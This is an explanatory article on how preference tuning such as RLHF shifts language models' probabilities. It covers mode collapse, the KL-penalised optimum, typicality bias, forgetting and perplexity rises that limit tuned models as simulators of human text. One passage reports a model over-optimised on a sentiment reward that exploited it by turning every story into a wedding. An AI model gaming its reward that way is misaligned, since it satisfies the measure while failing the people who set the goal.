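# Whether RLHF-tuned language models can still simulate human text and serve as world models

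## What does it mean to use a language model as a simulator?

A large language model is a program that estimates how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Software can then draw a continuation at random according to those estimates. Researchers use the model as a simulator when they have it answer opinion surveys in place of voters, play the subjects of psychology experiments, forecast elections, or stand in for a website on which another program practises. These simulations work only if the model produces each outcome about as often as it would really occur.

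A developer first trains a network to predict existing text, which produces a base model. The developer then trains the base model further to follow instructions and give answers that people like. This further training is called post-training, and it produces a tuned model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Most people only use tuned models. Post-training changes the probabilities that the model assigns to text, so we need to know how to measure that change to tell whether a tuned model can still simulate anything.

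### Predicting tokens

A language model works on tokens, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, describes as words, subwords or characters. At every step the model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given all the tokens so far. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

P(x₁, x₂, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

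If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 after "The capital of France is", and then gives a full stop 0.5, the continuation "Paris." has a probability of 0.45. To generate text, software draws one token, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text.

Pretraining compares these probabilities with real documents. At each position, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that followed. All the figures here use natural logarithms, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss, which is called the log loss. Perplexity is the exponential of that average. A model that spreads its probability evenly over k options has a perplexity of k, so perplexity is the number of equally likely options that would leave the same uncertainty.

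### Why log loss favours the true probabilities

Suppose that 70% of people answer A to a survey question and 30% answer B. A model gives A the probability q. Its average loss over many respondents is

L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

The slope of this curve is −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = 0.7, and the loss rises on either side. For any number of answers and any true shares, the expected loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true shares. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

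Many reasonable-looking scores lack the property. One example is the probability that the model gave to each respondent's answer, without the logarithm. Its average is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), or 0.3 + 0.4q, which keeps rising until q reaches 1, so training on it would produce a model that always answers A. Accuracy is also a poor guide, because a model that assigns 70/30 and a model that assigns 99/1 both name A as the most likely answer, and both are right about 70% of respondents. Their perplexities, however, are 1.84 and about 4.0. The second is worse than the 2.0 of a coin toss, because each of the 30% who answer B adds 4.6 to the overconfident model's total log loss, compared with 1.2 for the other model.

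The "true" probabilities in this argument are those of the text. If web pages often repeat a misconception, log loss is lowest for a model that repeats it equally often. A real network only approaches this minimum, since its data and capacity are finite.

### Measuring spread and distance

Density estimation means assigning every possible text a probability equal to its real frequency. Several quantities describe how a model falls short of this.

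Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is the average of −ln p over the distribution's own outcomes. The 70/30 split has an entropy of 0.61, an even split has 0.69 (the maximum for two options), and a certain outcome has zero.

KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. For people's answers P and a model's probabilities Q, it is the sum over all answers of P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)). Average log loss equals the entropy of P plus this divergence, so the loss is lowest when the two distributions are the same. The divergence depends on which distribution comes first. It is 0.78 from the people to the 99/1 model and 0.31 from the model to the people. The first value is larger because it gives heavy weight to answers that people give and the model almost rules out. The second weights answers by how often the model produces them, so it rises little when the model omits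 an answer that people give. Lambert's formula for RLHF, the best-known method of preference tuning, includes a KL penalty with the model in training first.

Total variation distance (TVD) is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that two distributions assign to each outcome. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcomes in common. A model that always answers A has a TVD of 0.3 from the survey, so 30 of 100 simulated respondents would have to change their answer to match it.

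| Model's probabilities for A/B | Log loss | Perplexity | Entropy | KL, people to model | TVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70/30 | 0.61 | 1.84 | 0.61 | 0 | 0 |
| 50/50 | 0.69 | 2.00 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 99/1 | 1.39 | 4.01 | 0.06 | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| 100/0 | infinite | infinite | 0 | infinite | 0.30 |

The last two rows differ by 0.01 in TVD and infinitely in log loss. The difference may hardly matter to a researcher who wants roughly correct survey totals, but it will matter to one who needs the probability of a rare answer. Researchers use the term "mode collapse" for this kind of concentration on one or a few answers where many would be expected.

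Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities during sampling. At temperature T, software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. A 70/30 split becomes about 84/16 at a temperature of 0.5 and about 60/40 at a temperature of 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the more likely answer approaches 100%. A temperature of about 5.4 would turn 99/1 back into 70/30, but choosing that value requires already knowing the true split.

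Calibration is the match between a model's probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model gives 100 statements a probability of 80% each and about 80 of them are true, it is well calibrated on those statements. If only 60 are true, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Good calibration does not imply much knowledge. If half the answers in a set of yes-or-no questions are yes, a forecaster who gives 50% to every question is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which answers are yes.

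### The stages of training

Pretraining, the first stage of training, rewards a model only for predicting existing text. Lambert shows the effect by giving Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model continues with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and a convention on plant varieties. This answers the question poorly, but it runs on the way web pages can. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model from the Allen Institute for AI, replies to the same words with two sentences giving Bush's name and his dates in office.

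Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually follows. Developers collect example answers to instructions and train the model on them with the same next-token loss. Given "What is the capital of France?", a base model may continue with a list of similar questions, and SFT teaches it to reply. Log loss is still lowest when the model predicts the true probabilities, but these are now the probabilities of the example answers. The model can therefore get better at predicting those answers while getting worse at predicting web text.

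Preference tuning changes the training target from imitating text to producing answers that are judged better. People, or a model of their judgements, compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on these comparisons to score answers, then sample answers from the language model and adjust it to make high-scoring ones more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Lambert points out that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) updates the model token by token, whereas RLHF works on whole responses and also trains the model away from bad ones. The reward depends on how good an answer is, not on how often people would write it. How far the model's probabilities move from the base model's depends on the penalty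 for drifting from the model that tuning started with.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a check, such as whether the answer to a math problem is correct. It rewards correctness, again regardless of how people would have answered.

The balance between training stages has changed since 2022. Lambert traces the standard recipe to OpenAI's InstructGPT, released that year, which used SFT on about 10,000 examples, then a reward model, then RLHF. Tülu 3, from 2024, used about a million examples for SFT, a million preference pairs and about 10,000 prompts for RLVR. DeepSeek's R1 then put large-scale RLVR near the start, followed by another round of SFT and a mixed round of reinforcement learning. Several developers now train separate specialist models and merge their skills into one; Kimi K3 draws on nine such specialists. "Tuned model" therefore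 covers models trained in quite different ways. Finding which stage caused a change requires copies of the model saved between stages, because comparing a base model with a finished chat model shows only the combined effect.

### The simulator idea

The language of simulation became common among AI safety researchers after *Simulators* (janus, 2022), an essay by a pseudonymous researcher then at the company Conjecture, applied it to models trained purely on prediction. Such a base model continues a text as its likely author would. If the prompt reads like the start of a letter from a retired farmer, the model will probably write what such a farmer would write, and if it reads like a physics paper, what a physicist would. Changing the prompt therefore changes whom or what the model imitates, but not the model itself. *Simulators* compares the model to the laws of physics, and the characters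 in its text, which it calls simulacra, to the things that move according to those laws. The same model can produce a clever character or a foolish one, because its training objective, the log loss, favours realistic text over correct text. The essay's claim is about how text unfolds when software samples from the model repeatedly, and it does not require the network to contain a working replica of the farmer. The argument rests on the log loss, and researchers disagree about whether the simulator description still fits a chat model after preference tuning.

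### Four meanings of "world model"

Researchers also call language models "world models", a term that causes confusion. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) calls the term "surprisingly ambiguous", with uses that range from learned simulators and video generators to models that predict observations and actions together. Four meanings matter for language models, and they differ in what the model is supposed to predict.

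A world model of text predicts what comes next in an arbitrary document, which is the same task models are trained on in pretraining. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term this way and measures the ability by perplexity on text such as Wikipedia articles and BBC news stories.

A world model of people predicts how human responses are distributed, as in the 70/30 survey. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark built from 20 datasets, scores models on a scale where 0 equals a uniform guess over the possible answers and 100 equals a perfect match. The best of its 45 models scored 40.80, and ten scored below zero. A negative score means that a model's predictions are further from the human responses than a uniform guess is, as with the 99/1 model in the table above, which is further from the survey (0.29) than an even split is (0.20).

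A world model of events assigns probabilities to possible outcomes, such as a rise in interest rates by December. Its forecasts are judged by what happens, regardless of what people wrote beforehand. A model that faithfully reproduces newspaper commentary could therefore forecast badly, because it would repeat the commentators' errors.

A world model predicts the state of an environment after an action. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) define it as a function that takes the history of an interaction and the latest action, and returns the next state and a signal of whether the task has succeeded. They test it in five text-based settings, including simulated households, an online shop and a collection of software tools. In a household, the action might be opening a drawer, and the next state would be a description of its contents.

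These abilities probably overlap to some extent. Zhu notes that ordinary text is full of actions and their consequences, so next-token prediction can teach a model about environments even though it wasn't designed to. But losing one ability doesn't necessarily mean losing the others. A tuned model may get worse at predicting the boilerplate and digressions of web pages, which raises its perplexity, without changing the probability it would give to a rise in interest rates. Even within a single test, a model can get the substance right but not the wording. In one of the text games that *From Word to World* covers, several descriptions fit the same underlying state, so a correct prediction of the state can still fail a word-for-word comparison.

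The same shift in probabilities can worsen predictions on one task and improve them on another. The overconfident 99/1 model predicted the survey badly because people really do disagree. But opening a particular drawer in a rule-governed household has only one result. If that result is A, the 99/1 model has a perplexity of 1.01, while the 70/30 model, which was perfect for the survey, has a perplexity of 1.43.

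## Why would training on human preferences change a model's probabilities?

Preference tuning moves a model's probabilities away from those learned in pretraining because it rewards good answers rather than common ones. We can use the standard RLHF formula to calculate the size of this shift for a given reward and penalty for change.

### The RLHF objective and its optimum

Take a single prompt. The starting model gives each possible answer y a probability π₀(y), and the model in training gives it π(y). A reward model gives the answer a score r(y). RLHF adjusts π to make this quantity as large as possible:

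J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

The first sum is the average reward of the model's answers. The second is the KL divergence from the model in training to the starting model. The developer chooses β, a positive number that sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

To find the best π, define a new distribution:

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z. If we put this in place of r(y) in the objective, π₀ cancels out:

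J(π) = β ln Z − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π*(y))

The remaining sum is the KL divergence from π to π*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Since β ln Z does not depend on π, the objective is highest when π equals π*. The ideal tuned model therefore multiplies each of the starting model's probabilities by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, with starting probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0.

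| β | Factor for A | A | B | C | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.99995 | 0.00003 | 0.00002 | 0.0005 |

At β = 1, a model that keeps its starting probabilities scores 0.5, because it gets the reward half the time and has no penalty. A model that always answers A gets the full reward, but a penalty of 0.69 lowers its score to 0.31. The optimal model scores 0.62. At β = 0.1, the penalty for always answering A is just 0.07, and the optimal model answers A almost every time.

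Without the KL penalty, a model maximises average reward by always giving the answer with the highest reward. As with the survey score without the logarithm, moving probability from a lower-reward answer to that one always raises the average. If several answers tie for the highest reward, the model can split all its probability among them in any way. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this concentration of probability distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and the training algorithm tried every possible text. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also traces the pressure to collapse to average reward, and describes the KL term as only counteracting that pressure.

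### Reward as evidence

Korbak and colleagues interpret the optimum as a Bayesian update, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. The starting model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the strength of the evidence for each text, and π* is the posterior. In one of their examples, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, exp(r/β) equals that probability, so the optimum is the starting model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. If one text has a 90% chance of being inoffensive and another has a 10% chance, the update multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by nine. Lowering β to 0.1 raises that factor to its tenth power, about 3.5 billion, which is the effect of ten independent pieces of equally strong evidence.

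Korbak and colleagues use this reading to explain why RLHF with a KL penalty can keep the fluency and variety of the starting model. The posterior is still a sensible probability distribution, but the tuned model now predicts the text that the starting model would produce if the text had to be good. If a researcher simulates an online argument to learn how often people are rude, a model conditioned on the text being inoffensive will give too low a figure.

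### Equally good answers keep their old ratio

Many prompts have more than one good answer. To compare two of them, divide their optimal probabilities, which makes Z cancel:

π*(A)/π*(B) = π₀(A)/π₀(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B))/β)

If two answers earn equal rewards, the last factor is 1 and their probabilities keep their original ratio at every value of β. Suppose B now also earns a reward of 1. At β = 0.1, A has a probability of 0.625 and B has 0.375, still a ratio of 5 to 3, while C's probability falls to almost 0.

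A rare good answer therefore stays rare. If one correct solution to a math problem has a probability of 0.5 before training, another has 0.001, and all other answers are wrong, ideal training raises the two to about 0.998 and 0.002. *SAGE* (2026) identifies this as a weakness of RLVR with a KL penalty, because unusual but valid reasoning remains hard to find even though it earns the full reward.

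A preserved ratio helps simulation, because answers that earn the same reward keep their proportions from the starting model. But a learned reward model will rarely give two different texts exactly the same score, and small differences in reward can overwhelm those proportions. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025), which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues consider two answers that start out equally likely and differ in reward by 0.1. At β = 0.001, which they describe as a commonly used value, the better answer becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. With a difference of only 0.01, it becomes 22,026 times as likely.

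β also decides whether the optimum favours a common, fairly good answer or a rare, better one. In another of their examples, the common answer has a starting probability of about 0.017 and a reward of 0.75, and the rare one has about 0.0026 and a reward of 1. The two are equally likely at β = 0.132. At 0.15 the rare answer is 0.8 times as likely as the common one, at 0.1 it is 1.8 times as likely, and at 0.01 it is about ten billion times as likely. Both answers stay common only within a fairly narrow range of β.

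### Does the direction of the KL divergence matter?

A common explanation for mode collapse is the direction of the KL divergence. Forward KL puts the target distribution first, like the divergence from the people to the model in the survey example, and reverse KL puts the model first. Lambert describes forward KL as "mode covering", since the model has to spread out over everything in the target, and reverse KL as "mode seeking", since the model can settle on one likely kind of answer and ignore the rest. SFT minimises forward KL from its example answers, while RLHF minimises reverse KL to π*, as derived above, so the explanation seems to fit. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) applies the same idea to the choice of penalty. Reverse KL worked better in its math experiments, and the paper suggests that forward KL kept entropy higher than was useful.

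GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this intuition comes from models that are too simple to match their target. If we fit a single bell curve to a target with two humps, minimising reverse KL puts the curve on one hump, while minimising forward KL stretches it over both. A model that can represent two humps will end up with both in either case, because both divergences are zero only when the model equals the target. Language models are much closer to this flexible case, so whether they collapse depends on how narrow the target is, which is determined by the reward, the starting model and β together. When β is low, or when good answers have equal rewards but very unequal starting probabilities, the target has a single peak, and a training run that collapses onto it has found the correct solution.

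Reversing the penalty in the RLHF objective, so that the starting model comes first, produces a different optimum:

π*(y) = β π₀(y) / (Λ − r(y))

Λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities add up to one. Answers with equal rewards again keep their old probability ratio. In the three-answer example at β = 0.1, B and C together keep nearly 5% of the probability with the forward penalty, compared with 0.005% with the usual one. At β = 0.001, however, they keep only about 0.05% even with the forward penalty. The penalty's direction affects how much probability the other answers keep at a given β, but it doesn't prevent the optimum from narrowing as β falls.

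### Why reinforcement learning can forget less than SFT

Experiments have found that reinforcement learning damages a model's other abilities less than SFT does. If reverse KL made a model lose everything except its most likely answers, we would expect reinforcement learning to do more damage. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two methods by training Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small tuned model, on math, science questions and tool use. The reinforcement learning rewarded only success and had no explicit KL penalty. At similar performance on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept nearly all of their scores on six unrelated benchmarks, while SFT lowered them substantially.

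They attribute the difference in forgetting to the source of the training answers. Reinforcement learning draws answers from the model itself and makes the successful ones more likely, so it mostly changes the probabilities of answers the model could already produce. SFT trains the model on answers from elsewhere, which may be very different from anything it would have written. To check this explanation, they tested a form of reinforcement learning that learns only from successes, and it caused roughly as little forgetting as the usual kind. A method that learned from fixed sets of good and bad answers caused roughly as much forgetting as SFT. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) supports the same explanation, finding that SFT also causes much less forgetting if developers regenerate its training answers from the current model on each pass through the data.

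Models forgot more when the KL divergence from the original model to the trained one, measured on the new task, was larger. A curve based on this divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy image-classification problem and 71% in the language models. In the toy problem, Shenfeld and colleagues could work out which correct labels would change the model least. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so SFT doesn't necessarily cause more.

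*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) treats the model as a mixture of an old behaviour and a new one. If the SFT data contain only the new behaviour and the two don't overlap, keeping a share s of the model's probability on the old behaviour adds ln(1/(1 − s)) to the loss. Keeping 30% adds 0.36 and keeping none adds nothing, so training pushes the old share towards zero. Minimising reverse KL to a target that includes the old behaviour preserves that behaviour. The result depends heavily on what the target includes, since SFT would also preserve the old behaviour at 30% if 30% of its examples showed it.

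The benchmark experiments measure forgetting as a loss of accuracy. A model can keep its accuracy while its probabilities get much worse, as the 99/1 model did on the survey. So evidence that reinforcement learning preserves abilities doesn't show that it preserves the spread of answers a simulation needs.

### Why a helpful assistant should say "probably"

Users want some narrowing. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, gives the example of a user who asks whether a claim is true when the model assigns it an 80% probability. A model that samples from its beliefs would answer "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20%. An assistant is meant to answer "probably" every time, because each user sees only one reply and a "no" would mislead one user in five. The entropy of the replies falls from 0.50 nats to zero, but each user can now see the uncertainty in the wording.

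Christiano's argument works for uncertainty about a fact, but not for simulating people, where the researcher wants to predict how answers vary. If 80 people say "yes" and 20 say "no", 100 simulated people who all say "probably" match none of them. The tuned model might still be able to state the 80/20 split when asked, but that is a different ability from producing the individual answers.

The reward in RLHF cannot encourage the right amount of variation, because the reward model scores each answer separately. Suppose users ask for a random number from 1 to 10. The answer 7 gets the same score whether the model says 7 in a tenth of conversations or in all of them. Only the KL penalty depends on how often the model gives each number. If all ten numbers earn the same reward, the optimal model keeps the starting model's proportions, but if 7 scores slightly higher and the KL penalty's weight,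 β, is small, the model will nearly always say 7.

### Raters prefer familiar text

Human raters may well introduce such differences. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have met before, and to judge text that is easy to process as more truthful and of higher quality. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters therefore favour conventional answers, which they call typicality bias. They write the reward as

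r(y) = true quality + α ln π₀(y)

plus a noise term. The base model's log probability serves as a measure of how typical a text is. If α is positive, the more predictable of two equally good answers gets the higher reward.

To test this, they took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters score answers for both correctness and overall helpfulness. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness score, but raters still tended to find the more predictable one more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 using log probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 ± 0.07 using those from GLM 4.5 Base.

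With this reward, the RLHF optimum raises the starting probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. Among equally good answers, the common ones therefore gain at the expense of the rare ones. If α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the power is 6.7, and three equally good answers with starting probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 end up at about 0.97, 0.03 and 0.002. Sampling from the starting model at a temperature of 0.15 would have the same effect.

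These numbers only illustrate the mechanism. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log probability per token, on HelpSteer's rating scale, whereas the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. Equally correct answers can also differ in quality. A clearly written answer might be both more predictable and more helpful, which would look like typicality bias in this test. The evidence that ratings favor typical text is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much of the collapse in finished models this preference causes. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) accepts that the bias would remain even with a perfectly estimated reward, but says collapse isn't inevitable, because some combinations of model and dataset produce outputs that are more varied than the texts they should resemble.

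### Does the optimum destroy information?

In principle, anyone who knows the reward and β can undo the ideal change. Reversing the formula gives

π₀(y) ∝ π*(y) exp(−r(y)/β)

where ∝ means "equal after rescaling". In the bottom row of the table above, dividing A's probability by 22,026 and rescaling returns 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The probabilities of B and C became tiny, but they still held the information about how likely the starting model thought each answer was. Without the KL penalty this would be impossible, because every starting model that gives A some probability would end up always answering A.

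*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives some probability to every answer the starting model did, and concludes that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse. The penalty does so only in a very weak sense, since at β = 0.1 a researcher would have to draw about 55,000 samples to expect to see C once. Someone who can read the model's probabilities directly can still find C's probability, but for practical purposes C is missing from the samples.

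Recovery also requires a very accurate reward. An error of 0.1 in the difference between two rewards makes the recovered ratio wrong by a factor of 2.7 at β = 0.1, and by a factor of more than 10⁴³ at β = 0.001. Users of commercial chat models don't normally have the reward model. Even a perfect reversal would only recover the model that RLHF started from, which is usually an SFT model rather than the base model.

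### What real training adds

The formula describes a perfect solution for a given reward, but the reward is an approximation that a model can exploit. OpenAI researchers once trained a model too hard on a reward for positive sentiment, and it turned every story into a description of a wedding party. According to Christiano, this happened because the sentiment predictor was probably much more confident about weddings than about other happy events.

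A reward model also merges the opinions of raters who disagree. Korbak and colleagues cite rater agreement of 68% in OpenAI's early work on summarisation and 72% for InstructGPT. RLHF commonly uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn such comparisons into rewards. If 70% of raters prefer A to B, A's reward is higher than B's by ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. When the two answers start out equally likely, the optimum at β = 1 is a 70/30 split, the same as the raters'. At β = 0.1, A becomes about 4,800 times as likely as B, so the model almost never gives the answer the minority preferred. More ratings would make the estimate of 70% more accurate but wouldn't change this result.

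Training can also narrow a model's outputs more than the objective requires. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. The ideal solution would keep the starting model's ratio between them. Across several values of β and repeated runs, all but one of the standard training runs ended up giving only one number, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. Chance probably plays a part, because training uses small batches of sampled answers, and a batch with few 2s does little to maintain the probability of 2. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan describe a similar problem, which they call "old-mode starvation", where an old behaviour fades because it is missing from the batches, even though the objective would preserve it.

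The effect was much milder when GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended requests with a learned reward model. With GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, a measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.220 to 0.193, and the average number of distinct kinds of answer barely changed, from 4.01 to 3.96. Variety in wording rose from 0.413 to 0.497. A training run may stop long before it reaches the optimum, so we can't tell from the formula alone how narrow a particular chat model is.

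The standard RLHF objective counts rewards and penalties only on the prompts that developers use in tuning. It has no term for the next sentence of a news story or a forum post, but the model's predictions there can still shift because the same network weights produce all of its probabilities. Shenfeld and colleagues found that a larger shift on the new task is associated with more forgetting elsewhere, but they say the mechanism is still unknown. Researchers therefore can't predict the effect on ordinary text from the objective alone and have to measure it.

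## How much worse do tuned models predict ordinary text?

Tuned models generally predict human-written text worse than the base models they came from, but how much worse depends heavily on the model. In 2026 tests on one set of conversations, tuning raised one model's perplexity by 4% and multiplied another's by 14.

### Perplexity before and after tuning

The main study of this question, *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li et al., 2024), compared Meta's Llama 2 with two tuned versions, Llama 2 Chat and Tülu 2, and the Allen Institute's OLMo with its RLHF version. It measured the models' perplexity on nine collections of text. Three resemble pretraining data and come from Wikipedia, scientific papers and C4, a large web crawl. A collection of BBC stories and a second set of scientific papers are newer than the models. Humpback contains instructions with answers, while OASST1 and Anthropic's Helpful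 and Harmless collections contain chats with assistants.

The tuned models consistently had higher perplexity than their base models. This is unsurprising on web pages, since tuning doesn't aim at them. But perplexity also rose on chats, where it would have fallen if tuning simply moved a model from predicting web pages to predicting conversations. The rise on chats is consistent with tuning that rewards good answers rather than common ones.

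Li and colleagues then fine-tuned both the base and tuned models on the training portion of each collection. The tuned models still had higher perplexity than the base models, even on the chats.

*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) measured Llama 2 7B and its Chat version on about 80 million words of web pages, code, academic papers, books and encyclopaedia articles. Perplexity per word was 9.86 for the base model and 13.91 for the Chat model. For OLMo 2 7B, it was 9.80 before tuning and 12.76 after DPO. Increasing the base model's size from 7 billion to 13 billion parameters lowered perplexity by only about 1, so tuning raised perplexity roughly three to four times as much as the extra parameters lowered it.

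The Chat model gives each word, on average, 0.71 times the probability that the base model does. This is a geometric average, so the ratios multiply, and a 100-word paragraph is about 10¹⁵ times less likely under the Chat model. This matters a great deal to a researcher who compares the probabilities of whole documents, but much less to one who only needs a plausible next word.

Newer models show the same pattern. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models predict what a person says next in a conversation. It used Reddit threads, the human side of chatbot conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat, and two datasets of people working through a task, MultiWOZ (finding restaurants and sights) and DialOp (planning a trip). Each cell below gives the base model's perplexity on the human text, then the tuned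 model's.

| Conversations | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral Small 24B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 13.2 → 23.2 | 10.7 → 13.4 | 13.3 → 86.0 |
| WildChat | 4.3 → 5.3 | 3.6 → 4.1 | 3.8 → 6.4 |
| LMSYS-Chat | 4.0 → 5.8 | 3.3 → 4.3 | 3.4 → 11.7 |
| MultiWOZ | 5.5 → 10.7 | 4.9 → 5.1 | 5.0 → 72.2 |
| DialOp | 12.5 → 23.6 | 10.9 → 12.4 | 11.9 → 144.0 |

These figures are per token, so we can't compare them directly with the per-word figures from *BehaviorBox*. Kang and colleagues report perplexity for six pairs of models on the five sets, and the tuned model did worse in all 30 comparisons. Among the three pairs in the table, perplexity rose least for Mistral and most for Qwen3 on every set. The tuned Qwen3 model is a reasoning model, which normally writes out long reasoning before answering. A short human reply with no reasoning before it may be very unlike what the model learned to produce,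 which might explain part of its very large increase in perplexity.

### Which words become harder to predict

An average over a large body of text doesn't show which parts a tuned model predicts worse. Tjuatja and Neubig trained a separate network to group words by their context and by the probabilities that two models gave them, then kept the groups on which the models clearly differed. Llama 2 7B and its Chat version differed on 26 groups, and the Chat model did better on 17 of them, despite its much higher overall perplexity. It was better at predicting conversational phrases, common grammatical constructions and many features of narrative style, while the base model was better at predicting source attributions and archival formatting. OLMo 2 also became better at predicting set phrases such as "have a word with" after DPO.

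The count of groups suggests that some of the loss concerns things a simulation may not need, such as the layout of a bibliography. It doesn't show that tuning improved predictions for most text, because groups differ in size and many words belong to no clear group. Formatting also can't explain all of the loss. Reddit comments contain little archival formatting, yet five of Kang and colleagues' six tuned models had at least 70% higher perplexity on them than their base models did. A tuned model may have learned common phrases very well and still be poor at predicting what a particular person will say.

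### Tuned models are surer of their own text

If a model matched human writing perfectly, its perplexity would be the same on human text as on its own, because both would come from the same distribution. Kang and colleagues test for this. On Reddit, base Llama 3.1 8B had a perplexity of 13.2 on people's comments and 19.3 on its own, while the tuned version had 23.2 on people's comments and 6.9 on its own. For Qwen3 14B, the base model's figures were 13.3 and 21.2, and the tuned model's were 86.0 and 3.3.

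Kang and colleagues describe the base models as close to parity, and the base models are much closer than the tuned ones. But base models predict their own comments noticeably less well than they predict people's, so they aren't perfect simulators either. Comments sampled from a base model probably take strange turns more often than real ones do.

Li and colleagues found a similar contrast in the probabilities of individual tokens. When a tuned model processes text it has generated, its most likely next token has an average probability of nearly 0.9. For base models the average is well below 0.7, both on their own text and on human text. Li and colleagues also counted the tokens with a probability above one in 100 million. On their own text, tuned models had far fewer such tokens than base models did, but on human text they had slightly more. The extra certainty from tuning therefore appears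 mainly when a model continues the kind of text it would write itself.

Tuning can also make a model worse at predicting text from its own base model. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) found that after RLVR on math problems, models assigned higher perplexity to solutions written by the base model, whether or not the solutions were correct. A model that perfectly optimized the RLVR objective with a KL penalty would not make any correct answer less likely, so this is further evidence that real training narrows a model more than its objective requires.

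### Anchor spans

To see how this certainty affects finished answers, Li and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each of 80 prompts from base and tuned models. The tuned models' answers were less varied overall, so the researchers first adjusted the sampling to make the comparison fairer. They used nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most likely tokens that together hold a share p of the probability. With p at 0.9 for the tuned Llama 2 70B and 0.7 for the base model, 44% of the tuned model's four-token sequences were distinct, compared with 49% of the base model's. With p at 0.9 for both, the base model's figure would have been 81%.

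Even after this adjustment, the tuned model repeated long passages across its answers far more often than the base model did. For a typical prompt, its most common ten-token sequence appeared in 60% of its answers, almost twice the base model's share. About a quarter of its answers shared a 25-token sequence, roughly the length of a sentence.

Li and colleagues then lined up the 100 answers to each prompt with MAFFT, a program biologists use to find matching stretches of DNA or protein. They call a passage of at least 30 characters an "anchor span" if it occurs at the same position in at least 20% of the answers. For a prompt about the main differences between Python and JavaScript, nearly all of the tuned model's answers contained the same anchor spans, word for word and in the same order, with more varied text in between. Across the prompts, answers overlapped most near the beginning and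 the end. Base models showed no such structure.

Common measures of variety can miss this problem, because a hundred answers can follow the same outline even when much of their wording differs. A researcher who uses them as simulated essays by a hundred different people will get far fewer than a hundred independent views.

Li and colleagues suggest that anchor spans act as an implicit blueprint, which helps the model "think ahead" when it writes a long answer. To look for further evidence, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on internal activations from the 28th of the 32 layers in Llama 2 7B. The probes predicted tokens one to three steps beyond the next one, and were more accurate for the tuned model on its own text than for the base model on its own text.

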